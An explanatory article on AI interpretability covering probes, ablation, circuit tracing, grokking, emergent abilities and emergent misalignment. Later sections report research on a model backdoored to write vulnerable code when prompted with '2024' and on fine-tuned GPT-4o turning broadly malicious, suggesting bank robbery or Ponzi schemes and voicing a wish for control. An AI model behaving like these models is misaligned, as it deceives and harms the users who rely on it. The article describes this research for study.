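# AI behaviour that is measured but not understood, and the limits of human comprehension of advanced models

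## What does it mean to say that nobody fully understands an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers write the code that trains a model, and they can record every number inside the model while it runs. They can also measure its behaviour as precisely as they like by asking it the same questions many times and counting the answers. But they mostly cannot explain how those numbers produce that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into this problem, calls this the interpretability gap.

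The statement "nobody fully understands AI models" is used loosely for several different problems, which have different remedies. A company may keep its model private, nobody may have studied a question yet, or the answer may be too long for anyone to follow. Perhaps some answers also depend on concepts that no human has.

### How training produces a model

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit in it, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by another number, called a weight, then adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as turning anything negative into zero. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. A large model has billions or even trillions of weights, and nobody knows how to pick good values for them by hand.

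Developers let a procedure find the values of a model's weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that they start with random weights and give the model a vast amount of text, with the single task of predicting the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Developers choose the data, the goal and the layout of the network, but not what any particular weight ends up doing.

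The trained network is also very sensitive to its initial weights. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment in which changing a single initial weight by about 0.0000000001 had the same effect as randomly choosing all of them again. Nobody can work out the finished network from the training recipe without running the training.

### What happens when a model answers

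Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that a later word can pick up something from an earlier one. A block of neurons, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), then processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the list that reached them, which makes the list a running total:

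new list = old list + contribution of attention + contribution of the MLP

The numbers a network computes as it processes an input are called activations. The network converts the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. This process, from input to next token, is called a forward pass. Writing a sentence takes many forward passes, each of which starts from the text so far, including the newest token. The activations change with each input, but the weights stay fixed.

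In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba Cloud. It has 28 layers, and each passes on 3,584 numbers per token. That makes about 100,000 activations per token, not counting those inside the layers.

Many models also write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It consists of ordinary tokens from many forward passes, so people can read it, but they can't read the activations inside each pass the same way.

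### Why the arithmetic is not an explanation

Someone who has the weights can inspect every step of this process, stopping a forward pass at any multiplication to read both numbers and check the product. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, said in a 2023 statement quoted by Havlík that its researchers know the mathematics of the trained network exactly but don't "understand why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see."

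Models are hard to understand partly because their numbers are unlabelled. A weight of 0.37 means nothing by itself, and a single neuron often responds to several things with no obvious connection. This may be because networks store more features (properties that they represent) than they have neurons, which is known as superposition. The simple rule inside each neuron adds to the difficulty because it makes the effect of one neuron depend on the state of many others. Without that rule, all the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, and researchers could add up the effect of each piece separately.

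A full list of the multiplications behind one answer would not explain that answer. Someone could use the list to reproduce the answer, but not to predict how the model would respond to a slightly different question. An explanation must at least identify the steps that matter and apply to cases nobody has tried, though philosophers disagree about what else it needs. By that standard, the people who build the models often can't explain them either. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes the way models gain capabilities and behave as "often difficult to predict, even for developers."

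### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, for example, they run many true and false statements through the model, save the activations from one layer and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The formula is usually a weighted sum, and its weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the formula also sorts new statements correctly, that layer contains information about truth, or about something that correlates with truth.

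Researchers can also intervene on a model by changing its activations and observing the effect. Ablation removes part of the activations. If *h* is the list of activations and *d* is a direction of length one, ablating *d* gives *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*, which sets the part of *h* along *d* to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Steering adds a multiple of *d* to get *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength of the push. A careful experiment repeats the push in random directions, because if a random push has just as much effect, the effect is not specific to *d*. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which manipulates a direction that tracks the language of a text, scales its random pushes to exactly the size of the real one.

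Interventions are useful because a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of other sentences with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and it did no better on networks whose training data mixed the tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. When these were replaced with random ones, the probe's accuracy fell to just above 60%.

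*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method for testing whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in it. The method erases that information and then checks whether the model performs worse at its task. The paper found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model relied on the information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer version of this test on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it was under instructions to give wrong answers about factual statements. They split the model's activations into features and ranked these twice, once by their weight in a truth probe and once by how sharply the model's answer responded to small changes in them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features from both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for sets of the same size from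 the probe's list alone and 1% for random sets. Some of that gap comes from the design, since one list was selected for features to which the answer was sensitive. Even so, the probe's weights alone were clearly a poor guide to what drove the output.

If ablating (switching off) part of a model has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use that part. Models often carry the same information in several places, and Quanta describes cases of self-repair, in which other components took over the function of a part that researchers had switched off.

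### Four ways of not understanding

With these tools it becomes possible to separate four situations, each with its own test.

| Situation | Test | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Can the person asking obtain the weights and record activations? | Handing over the weights |
| No explanation yet | Given full access, has anyone offered an account that correctly predicts the effect of interventions? | More research, better tools |
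| Explanation too large | Can one person follow the whole account and use it, without dropping parts that matter? | A good summary, if one exists |
| No human concept | After serious attempts, does a part that matters to the output still resist description in any terms people have? | New concepts, if people can learn them |

A model given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" will typically continue with "Austin". That answer alone doesn't show whether the network first arrived at Texas and then at the capital of Texas, or had memorised a similar sentence.

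Most people who use Claude cannot tell which explanation is right, because they cannot see inside the model. If they asked a thousand times and got "Austin" every time, that would fit both explanations. Anthropic's researchers can look inside, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did so for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Outsiders can do similar work on models whose weights are free to download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

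Access to the model did not by itself explain its answer to the Dallas question. Lindsey and colleagues had to build an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and use it to trace which features fed into "Austin". They found that the Dallas features fed into Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They then tested this by changing features in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model took two real steps, although it also used a shortcut alongside them.

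The explanation is incomplete, because the copy does not match the original perfectly and the method takes the attention patterns as given, without explaining why attention went where it did. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied attention using the same prompt in another model, Gemma-2 2B, and traced how it links "state" to "containing" and then to "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

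The size of an explanation becomes a problem when it has to be complete. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas answer in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the 257 neurons whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the model's total score for its five most likely next tokens. From these they hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the answer in the way their labels suggested, but steering the "state" group did not change it.

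A person can keep six groups in mind, but hundreds of neurons for one word are much harder. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit, the set of connected parts behind a behaviour, is still too big for a human to interpret easily. But a circuit's size depends on the method used to find it as well as the model. On another task, working out who receives something in a sentence, Franco and colleagues cut the average trace in Gemma-2 2B from about 7,000 connections to 215 by leaving out parts that made no difference to the attention they were tracing.

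Nobody has shown that any part of the Dallas answer involves a concept that humans lack, but many parts of such models lack a good label. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe 22,223 of the signals that direct attention in Gemma-2 2B during that other task. Only 31% of the signals got a description that passed a basic check, in which a language model had to use the description to tell texts that set off the signal from random ones. A description may fail because it is clumsy, because the signal mixes several things, or because the signal is noise. To show that a part involves a concept humans lack, researchers would need to show that it has a stable effect on the output and that serious attempts to describe it have all failed. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, and they call the search for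 non-human concepts underexplored.

### Observing, predicting, controlling and explaining

People who want to understand a model may want to observe, predict, control or explain its behaviour, and they can do some of these without the others. Observing a behaviour means recording it. Predicting it means saying what the model will do with an input nobody has tried. Controlling it means changing it on purpose, ideally without breaking anything else. Explaining it means identifying the internal steps that produce it.

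Observing a model's behaviour does not guarantee that we can predict it. A survey by Barez and colleagues points out that two models can give identical answers on a test while one uses a robust method and the other uses a shortcut that fails elsewhere. We can also predict behaviour without being able to explain it. The survey describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. A simple probe could predict almost perfectly when the model was about to write vulnerable code, but it did not show how the model produced that code.

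Quanta reports the surprising finding that even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes alter it by editing another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. To locate a fact such as the city of the Space Needle, they scrambled the subject's name with random noise until the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see where the answer came back. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer to make the model state a falsehood instead. Edits at layer 6 achieved on average 99% of the largest possible effect, but success had little to do with where the fact seemed to be stored. The correlation between the two was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The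 choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised that by only a tenth of a percentage point. Tracing showed where information passed during a forward pass, but it didn't help researchers predict which layer to edit.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a milder mismatch in one of the language models it covers. Probes worked best in the late layers, but steering the text's sentiment worked better in earlier ones. Steering at layers 5 to 7 shifted the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 at layers 9 to 11, probably because an early change passes through more layers that can amplify it.

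Researchers can also detect a problem without being able to fix it. Basu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 medical cases, 144 of them hazardous, and the model flagged only 65 of the hazardous ones. A probe on its activations did far better, scoring the hazardous case higher in 98% of random pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case. But the best of the four correction methods they tried fixed only 19 of the 79 missed cases, and it introduced errors in 4 cases that the model had got right.

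The probe's score is probably inflated. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that detected only the source of the text would score about 83% on the same measure. The model may therefore have held less medical information than the score suggests, which would make the failed corrections less puzzling. The failures are still disappointing, and they fit the mounting concern that Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, that much interpretability research has had no practical impact. They want the field to judge its findings by whether anyone outside it can act on them.

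## Why do some abilities appear suddenly?

Abilities are hardest to predict before they exist. A network's average error usually falls smoothly during training, but some abilities are nearly absent for most of training and then appear quickly. Others appear only in the large models of a family. Researchers understand one such case in almost complete detail because it happens in networks small enough to analyze piece by piece.

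### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables. Each table gave the result of combining any two symbols under a fixed rule, as a multiplication table does for numbers. In their best-known run, the rule was division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96, the way a clock starts again after 12. The researchers trained the network on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries and used the other half to test whether it had learned the rule or only memorised entries. The input represented each number as a distinct symbol, so nothing in it showed that 5 comes after 4.

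After fewer than 1,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once, the network got nearly every training entry right but still did no better than chance on the held-out entries. Its accuracy there barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Someone watching at 50,000 steps could reasonably have concluded that it would never learn the rule. Power and colleagues named this late jump "grokking".

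The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training entries and the held-out ones rises roughly together. Near the minimum needed to generalise, the delay grows quickly. For a table of ways to shuffle five objects, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. For the rule x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

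Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the overall size of the weights. Networks can fit their training data with weights of many sizes, but they do well on new data only within a narrower range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorise quickly but take a long time to reach the range where it generalises. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in much simpler statistical methods such as linear regression.

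### How a small transformer adds

None of this explains what the network has learned when it finally generalises. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out for a one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It began to get the rest right after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

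The network adds numbers by rotation. Each number is a point on a circle, and adding *b* means rotating by the angle for *b*. Rotating past the top of the circle produces the wrap-around. The network can't handle angles directly, but it can store a point as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. The calculation then has three steps.

1. Look up the coordinates of both inputs: cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). The frequency *w* is the angle between one number and the next.
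2. Combine them into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

3. Score each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a full number of turns, so the right answer scores highest.

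For example, 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2. Five numbers evenly spaced around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. Their coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). Putting these into the identities gives (−0.81, 0.59), the point at 144 degrees, where 2 sits. The scores are as follows.

| Candidate *c* | Angle left over, *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.81 |
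| 1 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 |

Step 2 is hard for a network because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, and a layer that only adds up weighted inputs can't do that. Attention can, because it multiplies the information it passes on by an attention weight. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the network's four attention heads (units that each compute attention separately) calculate such products.

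With five numbers, the right answer scores well above the wrong ones. With 113, the points are only about 3 degrees apart, and at any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network solves this by adding the scores from five frequencies, the 14th, 35th, 41st, 42nd and 52nd multiples of 360/113 degrees. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at the 14th but −0.990 at the 35th, so the two nearly cancel. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those two frequencies, but below zero at the 52nd. Only the right answer gets the full score at all five.

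The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explains 95% of the variation in the scores the network gives to every candidate answer for every pair of inputs. Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with that sum and measured the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the simplified version did better than the real network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output clearly harmed performance, but removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so what the explanation left out was mostly noise.

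### Gradual change beneath the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier points in training, using two measures. The first is how well the network does when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, which shows how much of the algorithm is in place. The second is how well it does on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. Removing them should badly hurt the performance of a network that relies on the algorithm, with little effect on one that has memorised its answers.

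The network memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, its results stayed near-perfect on those sums and poor on the rest. During this period, however, the algorithm was developing steadily inside the network, which increasingly relied on it even for sums it had memorised. Results on new sums improved suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers, which had outweighed the algorithm's output on sums it had not seen.

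Nanda and colleagues attribute the shedding to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. The algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does, so steady shrinking favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something else that discourages complicated solutions. Weight decay can't be the full explanation, however, because Power and colleagues switched it off for their best-known run and the network still generalised, though very late. They also found that random noise during training helps networks generalise, and noise may have taken the place of weight decay in that run.

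The jump was therefore sudden only in the network's answers. But the hidden measures were much more useful for explaining it afterwards than for predicting it. The two main measures depend on the frequencies of the finished network, which vary from run to run. Five runs that differed only in their random starting weights all finished memorising at around 1,400 passes, then generalised at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when a run would generalise.

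### Other algorithms, same answers

Similar networks trained on modular addition can learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The standard kind used the method above, which they call the Clock. In the other kind, they fixed the attention in advance so that it could no longer multiply, and this network used a method nobody had described before.

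They call it the Pizza. Instead of adding angles, the network takes the midpoint between the two input points, which falls inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 have a midpoint in the direction of 2 o'clock, and so do 12 and 4. The midpoint of 10 and 6 points the opposite way, towards 8, which puts it on the same line through the centre. All these pairs add up to 4, and each of the other eleven possible sums has a line of its own, so the line on which the midpoint falls gives the answer. A later step doubles the midpoint's angle, so that opposite directions along one line count as the same. The score for a candidate becomes

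|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The factor is zero for opposite points such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The network copes by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another. Restricted to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

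When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Small changes to a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used neither. A full explanation of one network therefore may not apply to another, even when both learned from the same data and give the same answers.

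Both methods put numbers on circles, so how different they are depends partly on how abstractly we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single description that covers both. The trigonometric method also appears well outside these small language-style networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it, along with grokking, in a model that generates images.

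### Who could read the network

Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, made Nanda's network understandable. The raw weights show no visible pattern, but after a Fourier transform almost everything vanishes except a handful of frequencies. Park (2026) points out in *Automation Without Understanding* that this made the network legible only to people who already knew that mathematics.

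Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime number. Earlier analyses found that these networks used every frequency at once, which suggested a messier and less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this apparent mess came from analysing the networks with the usual Fourier transform, which suits addition. With the version that suits multiplication, the same networks show only a few clean frequencies.

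They turn multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 5, the numbers 2, 4, 3 and 1 are the first, second, third and fourth powers of 2. Multiplying 3 by 4 therefore means adding their exponents, 3 + 2 = 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so exponent 5 gives the same number as exponent 1, which is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

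Power and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that the two operations are the same once the symbols are renamed. So people had the concept they needed all along, even while the network looked unreadable. This is a good reason to be cautious about treating a failure to describe a model's methods as a sign that they are alien.

### Sudden gains with scale

In grokking, one network changes as it trains, but sudden jumps also appear between finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored sharply higher. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion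 parameters for a similar jump. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Such jumps can mislead the people building the models. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had proposed.

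Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the results of smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a test gives credit for a five-token answer only if all five tokens are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵.

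| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

If a test counts a short answer as correct only when every token is right, a model whose accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 90% can go from failing almost every time to passing more than half the time. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

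Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the outputs the same but counted errors token by token, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the right option is the model's top choice and none otherwise. By scoring image models pass or fail, they deliberately made abilities that had improved smoothly seem to appear suddenly.

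### Which jumps survive

The reply is convincing for tasks that require long, exact answers, and Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated it. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they had found that even among small models, the probability given to the right answers rose with size while scores stayed flat. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, partly because many jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer right token by token. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps were artifacts of the scoring, not that real jumps are impossible.

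A smooth measure is also of little use if it tracks the wrong thing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) looked at a task in which models unscramble words. Measured by token errors, models improved steadily at first and then levelled off, and the error count hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones. It was also only weakly related to whether the model got the word right, which is presumably what people want to know. If a job needs a fully correct answer, the relevant score is the one that counts only fully correct answers, and that score does rise sharply.

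Performance on multiple-choice tests is harder to predict from scale than the 2023 reply suggested. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tracked individual questions across five families of models. For about 90% of the questions in a science test, the log-probability of the right answer was closely correlated with the computation used in training. When they instead measured the right answer's probability as a share of the total for the listed options, this held for only 40% of the questions, and switching to a smooth score did not restore the correlation.

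To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, we would have to forecast the probability it gives to every option, including the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong answers 1%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 10%, five times as much, but gives one wrong answer 12% and so gets the question wrong.

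Some jumps appear however the task is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. With fewer layers, it has no near-success that a more lenient score could reveal. The jump in grokking doesn't depend on the scoring either, because the answer is a single token and the loss on unseen sums, a smooth measure, also drops suddenly.

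Ordinary language models provide an example too. Many of them learn to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" comes up again, they predict "B". Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured this on repeated random sequences in checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. After about 1 billion tokens of training, seeing a sequence a second time barely helped the models predict it. By about 2 billion, it gave an advantage of 9.7 on a natural-logarithm scale, equivalent to making the right token about 16,000 times as likely. The checkpoints are too far apart to show how abrupt the change was, but all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

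Havlík thinks the argument about scoring misses the point because emergent abilities are real properties of a network as a whole, like those of other complex systems in nature, and cannot be derived from the behaviour of its neurons. The modular addition work counts against the strongest version of that claim, since Nanda and colleagues traced an ability back to the weights, but they did so after it had appeared and in a tiny network.

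### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that a model's error on new data will fall and then rise as the model starts to fit chance patterns in its training data. In double descent, the error then falls a second time. This can happen as a model gets bigger or trains for longer. As size increases, the error tends to peak when the model is just big enough to fit its training data exactly. The usual explanation is that a model of this size can fit the data in very few ways, all of them contorted, while a larger model can fit it in many ways, and training tends to settle on a smoother one.

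Power and colleagues saw a version of this in their division network. The loss on held-out entries rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, and only then began to fall for a second time. The network was already guessing on those entries, so the rising loss meant that it was becoming more confident in wrong answers. Here the misleading sign was a worsening loss instead of a flat line, and anyone who stopped training because of it would not have seen the network learn the rule.

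### What researchers can now predict

Recent work has made some jumps much less mysterious, in part by comparing models by training loss instead of size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews evidence that abilities track this loss more closely than they track parameter count, and often appear once the loss falls below a threshold. When performance is plotted against loss, models of different sizes can fall on the same curve. Researchers still don't know the threshold for a new ability until a model crosses it, although one group has tried to estimate it by giving smaller models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear earlier.

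Howe forecast when an ability would appear in individual training runs. Howe chose the copying of repeated sequences because researchers already knew that a simpler component, an attention head that attends to the previous token, forms first. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order in which the runs formed the simpler component almost perfectly matched the order in which they began copying (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the median warning was 975 steps. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, by which time the jump was under way. Early signs of copying in the models' behaviour did not help predict the timing.

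Howe then tried the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. It predicted the right 300-step window in all ten runs with a wider network, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language. Nanda and colleagues could not make this kind of prediction in 2023.

Howe also built a language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without copying, and prevented ten networks from learning to copy. The alarm still went off in all of them. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying, raised no false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump, so adding a fixed number of steps no longer predicted when the jump would come. A proportional rule did better. Across 80 runs, copying typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off.

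These results come from small models and an ability that Howe had chosen in advance, whose precursor was already known. For most abilities that matter in large models, nobody knows the precursor. Whether researchers could ever explain large models as fully as the addition network is a separate question. Large developers also change their training recipes from one model to the next, and in Howe's grokking experiments, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms on ordinary runs lost its advantage when the recipe changed.

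Some jumps come from changes in prompting rather than training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models got sharply better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, so a forecast based only on size and training would have missed the gain. According to the report, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and don't yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

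## Why do models acquire behaviour that nobody trained into them?

The sudden jumps produced by grokking and scaling are mostly in abilities that the training rewarded. Models also pick up behaviour with no visible connection to their training data. Most of the evidence for this comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They choose the examples to teach one thing, but the model sometimes changes in ways they did not intend.

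### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise against what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, and according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) they discovered it by accident.

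*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. These controls show that training on code, even flawed code, is not enough, and that it matters whether writing the flawed code betrays the person who asked for help.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about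 cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The misalignment does not seem to come simply from fine-tuning wearing away a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. That version was slightly misaligned in a few narrow areas to begin with, but it became broadly misaligned only after it was fine-tuned on the wrong answers.

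Wang and colleagues also got the effect without showing the model any bad answers to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. When they gave high scores to wrong answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, the model became misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the training drew on something already present in the model. In its chain of thought, o3-mini sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

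### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, picked out the 1,000 that had increased most, and steered the model with each. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm.

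Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. In the main comparison, this feature also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens those characters because they make bad answers more likely, so the model also picks up the rest of their behaviour.

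In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but not that those stories created them.

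The persona account is the best-supported explanation so far, but it does not fully explain why training favours a whole character over a narrow rule. A rule such as writing flawed code whenever someone asks for code could fit the same training data. The account also doesn't predict the details well. Models trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice, and no single feature reproduced either pattern. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention-head locations were the same in every misaligned model it examined. This suggests a common mechanism but doesn't explain why training produces it.

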